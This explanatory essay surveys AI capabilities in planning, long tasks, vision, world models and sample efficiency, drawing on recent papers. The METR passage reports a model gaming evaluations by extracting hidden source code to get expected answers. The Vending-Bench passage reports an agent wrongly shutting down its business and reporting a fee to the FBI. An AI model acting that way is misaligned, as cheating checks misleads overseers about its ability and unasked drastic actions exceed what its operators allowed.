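In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own partner is there too.

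On the Tower of Hanoi, the models coped with small stacks but did much worse beyond about eight disks, where they made invalid moves or repeated positions. Most of them failed the river crossing with three or more pairs, although the three-pair version takes only 11 moves. The models also wrote less reasoning once a puzzle got too hard for them. When the researchers gave them a step-by-step method to follow for the Tower of Hanoi or a checker-jumping puzzle, they still failed at about the same sizes.

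*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within days and objected, among other things, that the models could not write enough to give the full solution. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could write. When the *Comment* asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models got 15 disks right in under 5,000 tokens.

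The objection is correct for 15 disks but can't explain failures at eight, where the solution takes 255 moves and fits easily. A small error rate is a better explanation. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will finish eight disks about 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time, and 15 disks practically never. That would look like a sudden collapse even if the model understood the method. However, the successful programs are weaker evidence of planning than the *Comment* suggests, because the Tower of Hanoi program is in many textbooks and a model can write it from memory without planning.

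The other, more embarrassing objection was that Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. With a boat for three, the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs. In a later version of the paper, the researchers restricted the analysis to smaller crossings and replied that the models had already failed at three pairs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both experiments and found partial support for each side. Models still had trouble at around eight disks when they could give the solution in instalments, so output limits did not fully explain the failures. But models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs when the puzzles had a solution.

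The large crossings are easier than the one with three pairs, so success on them doesn't contradict the failure there. They are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and then two couples can cross, one couple can row back, and so on until everyone is over, with nobody ever apart from their partner. That routine doesn't work with three pairs and a boat for two, where at one point two people have to row back together, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. The models of early 2025 could follow a pattern for a long time but were poor at finding a short plan that required a detour. Apple's researchers had found a real weakness, even though their experiment had the flaws that critics pointed out.

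### Language models against planning programs

Five months later, a much harder test gave a different result. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) took eight types of problem, including block stacking, elevator control and delivery by truck, from an international competition for planning programs. They generated 45 new problems of each type so that no model could have seen the answers. The block problems had up to 477 blocks, and some involved plans of more than a thousand actions.

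The models had to write out the whole plan with no tools, and a program checked every action. Corrêa and colleagues compared them with three of the best classical planners, programs that read the rules in a formal language and search for a plan using estimates of how far each situation is from the goal. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. The researchers have since added newer models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026.

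| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gap of 11 problems between Gemini and the best planner means little, because a different choice of eight puzzles could easily have reversed it. Gemini did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in a puzzle about making sandwiches for children, where it solved 44 of 45 problems and the best planner solved 31. On a puzzle about planetary rovers, it solved 16 and the planner LAMA solved 34. Some of the block problems also test bookkeeping more than search, because Gemini often used the simple method of putting every block on the table first. Even so, Gemini kept track of hundreds of actions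 without a mistake, which the models in Apple's study had failed to do. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 actions for an elevator problem.

Gemini solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were disguised. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight puzzles from their structure, so it could have been remembering how to solve them. But it solved seven fewer problems on those four puzzles and seven fewer on the four it never recognised, so recognising a puzzle doesn't seem to have helped much.

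Classical planners keep two large advantages. They run on one processor core and often finish in seconds, whereas the language models need racks of specialised chips. Classical planners are also still decisively ahead at finding the shortest plan, according to Corrêa and colleagues, whose own tests accepted any valid plan.

Engineers can also combine the two. In *GenePlan* (2026), a language model writes programs that each try to solve every problem of a given type, and an evolutionary search keeps the better programs for the model to improve. The score is the length of the best known plan divided by the length of the plan found, so matching the best known plan scores 1. The resulting programs averaged 0.91 over eight types of problem, against 0.93 for Fast Downward with half an hour per problem. The language model was GPT-4o, from 2024, which planned poorly by itself. Its programs got much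 worse when the researchers removed meaningful names from the problems, as the earlier tests would suggest.

As of late 2026, language models can plan in puzzles with stated rules, contrary to the old claim that they can't plan. Some can also plan when the rules aren't stated. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked out how to play the ARC-AGI-3 games before planning its way through them.

### How long a task can a model complete?

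Progress on real projects is harder to measure. The best-known attempt is *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The paper defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. It introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

To measure it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Long tasks are harder for agents as well as slower for people, so METR fits a curve to the results. With t for the time a person needs, it has the form

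chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For an 80% success rate, (t/h)ᵇ has to equal one quarter. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two.

An eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours, not, as people often assume, to how long the AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems strung together are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could share them out. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault, so the worker has to remember what has already failed.

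Horizons grew so fast during 2026 that METR's tasks became too short to measure them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* having predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval was wide because the suite contained few very long tasks, and the figures for how long those take people were often guesses. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

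When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert lists a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

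On 20 November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

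"About a week" is a rough figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour week could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

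### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR times people who are new to each task, like freelancers on their first day, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. Most jobs also involve colleagues, vague requests and results that a program can't check. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do.

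Figures from OpenAI show how much difference this makes. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before METR's update, measured how its agents did on work assigned by its own researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed without help 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. A success rate a little under half on tasks of about three hours puts the agents' 50% horizon at somewhat less than three hours for that kind of work, far short of a week.

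Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% success, where the gap is wider. He extends METR's trend to September 2026 and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at roughly 12 and nine minutes. However, METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which Naam extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do as assigned, an objection Naam lists himself. If a quarter of a company's requests are impossible, no worker, human or AI, can reach 80%. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but the direction agrees with what METR found on messy tasks. It also agrees with *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's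 standard for an employee on real tasks from its office.

As part of METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgement, and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, but also that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", where models a year earlier had been "clearly below". Both can be true only if a design can pass and still not be worth using. Either way, models were improving at this kind of work but had not caught up with people.

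### Running a vending machine for a year

Simulations can test whether a model stays on course over much longer periods than METR's tasks do. Andon Labs, a small company, built one around a vending machine. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders, recalled wanting to know whether an AI could keep a business going, not whether it could answer questions about running one.

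The business is simple to run. The agent orders snacks, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a small daily fee. In the first version of the test, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, more than four times its starting money, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, but the goods weren't due until the afternoon, so it could not restock. It decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and then reported the continuing daily fee of $2 to the FBI as a crime.

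Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, which suggests that forgetting was not the main cause. The breakdowns usually began with a small misreading. The agent treated it as fact in each later decision, and nothing prompted it to go back and check.

The second version lasts a simulated year, and Epoch AI says it adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 turned $500 into more than $7,000. They no longer broke down, but they negotiated weakly, failed to vet suppliers and stopped following good strategies. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would bring in about $63,000. No person has earned that in the simulation, so the figure only roughly indicates how much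 more the models could have earned.

### A missing component or a weak skill?

For closed puzzles, the evidence strongly suggests that language models were weak at planning rather than missing a component for it. If a component had been missing, developers would have had to build one. GPT-3.5 solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems, while GPT-5 solved 205 with its tools switched off and no separate planning program. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 did better probably because OpenAI had trained it specifically for problems that require reasoning.

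Kambhampati replies that a reasoning model's training follows the same pattern as his external checker: the model proposes answers, a program tests them, and training adjusts the model's weights based on the results. The checking now happens during training instead of when the model is used. This is a fair description, and it means he was right that generating text was not enough without some way to test it. But his group had also argued that language models would continue to need outside help to plan, and the best ones no longer need it on these puzzles. An external checker still adds certainty, which matters a great deal if the plan is for a power station.

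With long projects, it is harder to tell whether language models need more training or lack some necessary ability. In reinforcement learning, a model can get feedback on thousands of attempts at a puzzle in a minute, but a three-month project provides feedback only after three months, and people may disagree about how well the model did. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Slower progress elsewhere is what one would expect if the skill is trainable but feedback is scarce, or if the models lack some ability, so it doesn't settle the question.

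The way models fail is more informative. In the vending machine business, the agents knew they had to order stock before they could sell it, but they went wrong when they believed something false about a delivery or trusted a bad supplier. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On an open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. A better planner would not have prevented these mistakes, because a planner must be given the goal and the current state of the world, which the models got wrong.

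## Do chatbots understand images and the physical world?

GPT-5 did far better on general knowledge, which includes everyday physics, than on vision in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring. People have written a great deal about how objects break and bounce, so a model can describe a physical event well and still misread a picture of one. This matters for any system that has to act on what it sees, such as an agent clicking through a website or a robot clearing a table.

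### How an image becomes tokens

A language model works on tokens, so a chatbot has to convert an image into something similar to tokens. In the usual design, software shrinks the image and cuts it into small squares called patches. A neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and adjusts the list based on the other patches. These lists enter the context window alongside the question, and the language model processes them much as it processes text.

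Suppose a phone takes a photo 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. Shrinking it to 1,024 by 768 and cutting it into squares 16 pixels across gives 3,072 patches. Many models then merge each block of four patches, which leaves 768 tokens. Each token represents a 125-pixel-wide square of the original photo, and a letter that was 20 pixels tall is about five pixels tall when it reaches the encoder. These sizes vary between models, and the companies behind the leading chatbots publish little about the ones they use, but keeping more detail takes more tokens and more computation.

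Detail can also disappear inside the encoder. Developers commonly train the encoder to match pictures with their captions, a method OpenAI introduced in 2021 under the name CLIP. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" doesn't give the number of shells or the direction the dog is facing, so training does little to make the encoder record either. In 2024 Shengbang Tong and colleagues collected pairs of plainly different photos that CLIP converted into nearly identical numbers. Chatbots of the time often gave wrong answers to questions about the differences.

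A chatbot without extra tools encodes a picture once and works from that encoding, whereas a person who loses count can look again. Some chatbots have tools that let them crop and enlarge part of an image. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) used 85 puzzles that require repeated looking, such as counting the regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 solved nine of the puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved three. The three people tested averaged 96%.

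### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published on 24 November 2026, is the best-known recent test of simple skills, though it is only partly about vision. It contains 544 questions that most people would find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

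The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from about 81% to 92%. Part of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they were capable of these tasks but unreliable.

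Kelly and colleagues started from embarrassing failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the ability involved and wrote new exam questions for each ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure had to look absurd. Because the exam targets known weak spots, a model that gets 3% of it wrong probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary simple questions.

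Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% from miscounting objects. But 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, and these would have produced about the same share of the errors if image and text questions had been equally hard. Perception errors are therefore overrepresented, but by less than the 73% figure suggests. Reasoning cannot recover a detail that the image encoder has discarded, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text, which is better evidence that perception is a separate problem.

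*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in October by classifying 8,573 failures from 24 models on a different set of visual questions. Errors in perception accounted for 53% of the failures and errors in abstract reasoning for only 5%. Most of the rest were wrong inferences about things the picture implied but didn't show.

A harsher selection of questions gives much lower scores. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly, then removed the questions that were easy for current models. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the remaining 2,876 questions within three tries, the best result of eight models, but only 27.5% of those about counting. This selection ensured that people would score close to 100% and models would do badly, so the overall gap between them is not very informative. The differences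 between skills are more useful. Astra solved 83% of the questions about fine differences between similar things, three times its rate for counting. Su and colleagues gave Astra the images at full resolution, so shrinking them beforehand cannot explain its trouble with counting, although OpenAI's software may have shrunk them afterwards.

### Rolling balls and hidden objects

Still pictures don't test whether a model knows how things move. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that break their expectations. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is normal on an empty path but impossible through a brick, so a model can't find the answer from the ball's movement alone. Other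 scenes test whether a model knows that objects still exist when they are out of sight, keep their shape and don't jump from place to place.

People judged 96.4% of the videos in the main set correctly. The best chatbot model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 55.6% right, and guessing would give 50%. Bordes and colleagues used a majority vote of three people and the best of several runs for each model, which raises both figures, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

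No chatbot released in 2026 appears to have a published score on IntPhys 2. The closest evidence comes from Physion++, which uses pairs of scenes that start with the objects in the same places but differ in a hidden property, such as friction, that changes what happens next. *PhysMind* (2026), published in August, reported that GPT-5.5 predicted both outcomes correctly for about 22% of pairs, compared with about 23% for random guessing.

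Models have improved more at reasoning about space. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Apple, 2024) found that leading models performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, in which the test-taker sees a few photos of a scene taken from different positions and has to locate something that is out of view in one of them. GPT-5 scored 47.6% on the full set of 21,154 questions, compared with 32.4% for guessing. It got 93% right when the camera had turned on the spot, but only 34%, hardly better than chance, when the camera had moved around a central object.

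Later researchers have mostly used a subset of 1,050 questions.

| Test-taker | Score on the subset | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 56.3% | *SpatialOPSD* (2026) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 63.9% or 70.9% | *Spatial-TTT* (2026) and *SpatialOPSD* |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 74.3% | Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialBrain* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 67.2% | Zhou and colleagues |
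| GPT-5.6 Sol with 3D memory and tools | 87.6% | Zhou and colleagues |

The two figures for Gemini 3 Pro differ by seven points, so smaller differences in the table may come from how researchers ran the test. The change in the last row is larger. Without changing Sol's weights, Zhou and colleagues gave it a scaffold that estimates each object's position from the photos, combines the estimates into a single 3D map and lets the model query the map. When they removed the map, the score fell to 75.2%.

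Special training can also raise the score. A small model called ACE-Brain reached 86.3% on MindCube, far above GPT-5.5, but scored 41.4% on another spatial test, OmniSpatial, where GPT-5.5 scored 67.8%. ACE-Brain had apparently become good at one sort of puzzle without gaining a general sense of space. Large general models have gaps too. In November, *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra got 98% of questions about height right but only 27% of those about distance. Its overall score of 71.8% was slightly below that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the previous year.

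### LeCun's case against predicting text

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks weaknesses like these follow from the way chatbots learn. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in late 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs, and in July 2026 he told a conference in Paris why he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

His argument starts from a difference between words and images. A language model can give a probability to each of the perhaps 200,000 tokens that might come next. A small colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has 256¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ possible versions, a number with more than 470,000 digits. Most of the differences between those versions are noise, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. If developers train a network to predict the pixels with the smallest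 average error, the best prediction is a blurred average of all the positions the leaves might take.

Text doesn't have this problem because a writer has already left out details like the leaves. LeCun thinks this is also why text isn't enough. A system that learns only from other people's summaries gets no practice at extracting what matters from raw experience, and the summaries omit much of what a body needs to know, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. He often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly two million bytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is comparable to all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read.

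The calculation is less persuasive than the rest of the argument. Bytes are a poor measure of information because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children born blind also grow up understanding objects and space. But they have touch and movement, which a language model lacks, so LeCun could reply that contact with the world through any sense is what matters.

### Predicting abstractions

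LeCun's alternative, which he set out in 2022, is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. It also predicts what comes next, but it predicts a summary of the next scene instead of the pixels. If x is what the system sees now, a is an action and y is what it sees afterwards, training reduces

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where E is an encoder that turns a scene into a list of numbers and P is a network that predicts how the list will change. Because E also learns, it can drop the leaves and keep the branch. It could also cheat by turning every scene into the same list, which would make prediction trivially perfect, so designers have to add something to training that prevents this.

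To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions in P and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process. *AMI Labs*, a page by Serena, one of the company's investors, describes the same aim of predicting the consequences of actions.

The best demonstration came from Meta in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Its researchers trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Without further training, the model controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a rival model that generated video took about four minutes.

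Its results on intuitive physics are less impressive. On the first version of IntPhys, which had simple scenes, the original V-JEPA scored 98.3% and a network that predicts pixels scored 59.4%, consistent with LeCun's argument. On the more realistic IntPhys 2, both scored 53.8%, and V-JEPA 2 scored slightly higher, at 57.5%. In November 2026, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* trained simple classifiers on a V-JEPA 2 model's internal activity. The classifiers could tell which of four visual styles a video had about 98% of the time, but whether its events were possible only about 58% of the time. Abstraction may still be the right approach, but so far these models haven't learned the physics that LeCun expects it to provide.

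AMI Labs has shown little in public. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new papers from LeCun's circle included a mathematical proof about JEPA's training target and a finding that current models are brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, a co-author of IntPhys 2 who now runs AMI's work on world models, declined to discuss products and described the company as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

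Critics of LeCun point out that leading chatbots are no longer purely text models. Developers now train them on images, and sometimes on sound and video. MindCube scores also rose considerably from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 without a switch to JEPA. The argument about blur applies only to networks that predict an average. Modern image and video generators use a method called diffusion, which turns random noise step by step into one definite picture, so they can show the leaves moving in one particular way.

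World Labs, a company co-founded by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, is pursuing that approach. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model, trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes, that can generate up to a minute of video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. The company says that Atlas reconstructs real places better than specialised models do, and that it keeps improving with more computing power. If so, a system can learn a good deal about space by generating what it would see. But a robot needs to know whether a particular glass will tip over, and a generated video can look convincing and still get that wrong.

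### What robots can do

Robots provide a more direct test of whether a language model's knowledge is useful in the physical world. In July 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 showed that some of it is. Its developers took a model trained on web text and images and taught it to write robot movements as if they were words, by dividing the range of each movement into 256 steps and giving each step its own token. When told to pick up the extinct animal, the robot picked up a toy dinosaur, which no robot demonstration had taught it to do. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. But it learned no new movements from the web and could only apply the ones in its robot data to new objects and instructions, much as LeCun would predict.

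Later systems have gone further with the same approach. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, with some mistakes. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) describes a model trained for physical tasks that did about as well on general image tests as an ordinary model of the same size (69.4% against 68.4% on one test and 66.1% against 68.5% on another). Training a model for physical tasks therefore need not weaken its other abilities.

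Developers of many of these robots have also found it useful to add a component that chatbots lack. A robot's hand must receive new commands dozens of times a second, faster than a large language model can produce them. In 2025 Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, paired a large model with a much smaller network. The large model, which has seven billion weights, interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second, and the smaller network issues movement commands 200 times a second.

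As of late 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, and other robots move goods around warehouses and load parts in car factories. In demonstrations, robots also fold laundry and clear tables. The taxis rely on detailed maps, sensors and years of work on that one job. It is much less clear how long a general-purpose robot can work unsupervised in an unfamiliar home, because most of the evidence comes from the companies selling the robots. Investors expect progress, and AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a wave of start-ups, including one founded by a researcher who felt that language models were leading him to a dead end.

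The shortage of data is an obvious reason for slow progress. The internet contains trillions of words but hardly any recordings of the forces involved in using a hand. A robot that learns by trial and error must do so in real time, and it breaks things. Moravec's explanation, that movement evolved over a far longer period than speech, is compatible with this, but only the shortage of data suggests a remedy, collecting more data or simulating it.

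### Does AGI need a body?

Some definitions of AGI require physical skill. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car. No chatbot could pass either test without a robot.

Hendrycks and colleagues, Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and Turing's game all exclude physical skill. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", but it is unclear whether that covers only work done at a desk. If it also covers physical work, a system confined to a computer might not qualify, because nurses, builders and cooks do a large share of the world's paid work. ARC Prize's phrase "any skill a human can" would include physical skills such as juggling if taken literally, but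 its tests involve only grids on a screen.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI and DeepMind's newer scheme both cover vision, though neither requires physical tasks such as picking up a coffee mug. A chatbot can therefore lose marks under either one for miscounting mugs.

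## Do chatbots learn quickly, work reliably and have original ideas?

Testers can score memory, planning and vision separately, but some alleged gaps are harder to isolate because they would affect almost everything a chatbot does. Critics say that language models need far too much practice to learn anything, make too many mistakes to work alone, and never have a new idea. It isn't obvious that developers could fix any of these problems by building and adding a separate part.

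### What a child hears and what a model reads

Judged by how much more language they train on than people encounter, models have very poor sample efficiency, which is the ability to learn a skill from little experience. By the age of 13, a child may have encountered about 100 million words. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). A token is a little shorter than a word, so the model had roughly 100,000 times as much language. Patel made a similar estimate for adults in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. At 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while the leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions.

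Grammar accounts for surprisingly little of this. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023 and limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. A standard test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and measures how often it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) cites scores of 81.7% in Dutch and 78.6% in Chinese for models trained on 50 million words, and reports that a French model trained on 100 million words also learned grammar well.

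Models seem to need more text to learn meaning than to learn grammar. For *Baby Scale* (2026), researchers trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of six months and three years. With more text, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on artificially generated text. This fits the distinction Mahowald and colleagues draw between formal and functional competence. A model probably needs most of its trillions of tokens to learn about the world, and relatively few to learn English.

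People also often compare how teenagers and driverless cars learn to drive. Patel assumes a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on LessWrong, says that Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles and that Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion with its supervised system. Those totals overstate how much driving the systems needed, because they include many miles driven after the cars could already drive well. But even counting the teenager's 16 years of seeing and moving as practice, Patel estimates that the companies needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data.

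### Chollet's definition

ARC Prize's definition of AGI echoes *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a known task proves little, because developers can buy as much of it as they like by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. For each task that a system masters, a simplified version of his measure is

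generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

averaged over a chosen range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from anything the system has met before. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has been exposed to since. If one chess player needs 100 games to reach a certain standard and another needs a million, they are equally skilled, but the player who needed 100 is much more intelligent by this definition, provided that both started with the same knowledge.

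Chollet doesn't think anything is intelligent in general, so the range of tasks has to be specified. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, but could not survive on Venus. People are likewise poor at planning more than a few years ahead and can hardly reason in four dimensions. He therefore proposed measuring AI on human tasks, using puzzles that assume only what babies seem to know about objects, purposeful behaviour, small numbers and simple geometry.

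*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that such a benchmark may measure skill at one type of puzzle. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 makes this objection more pressing. That test also counts only the actions a model takes while playing, whereas Chollet's formula would include everything the model learned in training.

### Does training stand in for evolution?

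Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks poor sample efficiency is part of a deeper problem. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models resemble the first student, "but even more".

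The usual reply is that people don't start from nothing. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, from February 2026, the head of Anthropic said that a model begins as random numbers, whereas a baby's brain is already organised. Amodei therefore places pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, somewhere between human evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. He admits that it is a real puzzle why models need so much more data than people do. But he says a trained model learns very well from whatever is in its context window, so the fair comparison is between a trained model and an educated adult when both meet something new.

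*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues that shows how much people depend on what they already know. The researchers altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and enemies by sight. When the main visual clues were all hidden at once, players took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under two.

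The small size of the genome is a problem for the comparison with evolution, however. Human DNA has about three billion letters, which would fit into less than a gigabyte, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel concludes that evolution can't have handed down anything like the contents of a trained model. It could have handed down a very good method of learning, but then people would have a better algorithm, not just a head start.

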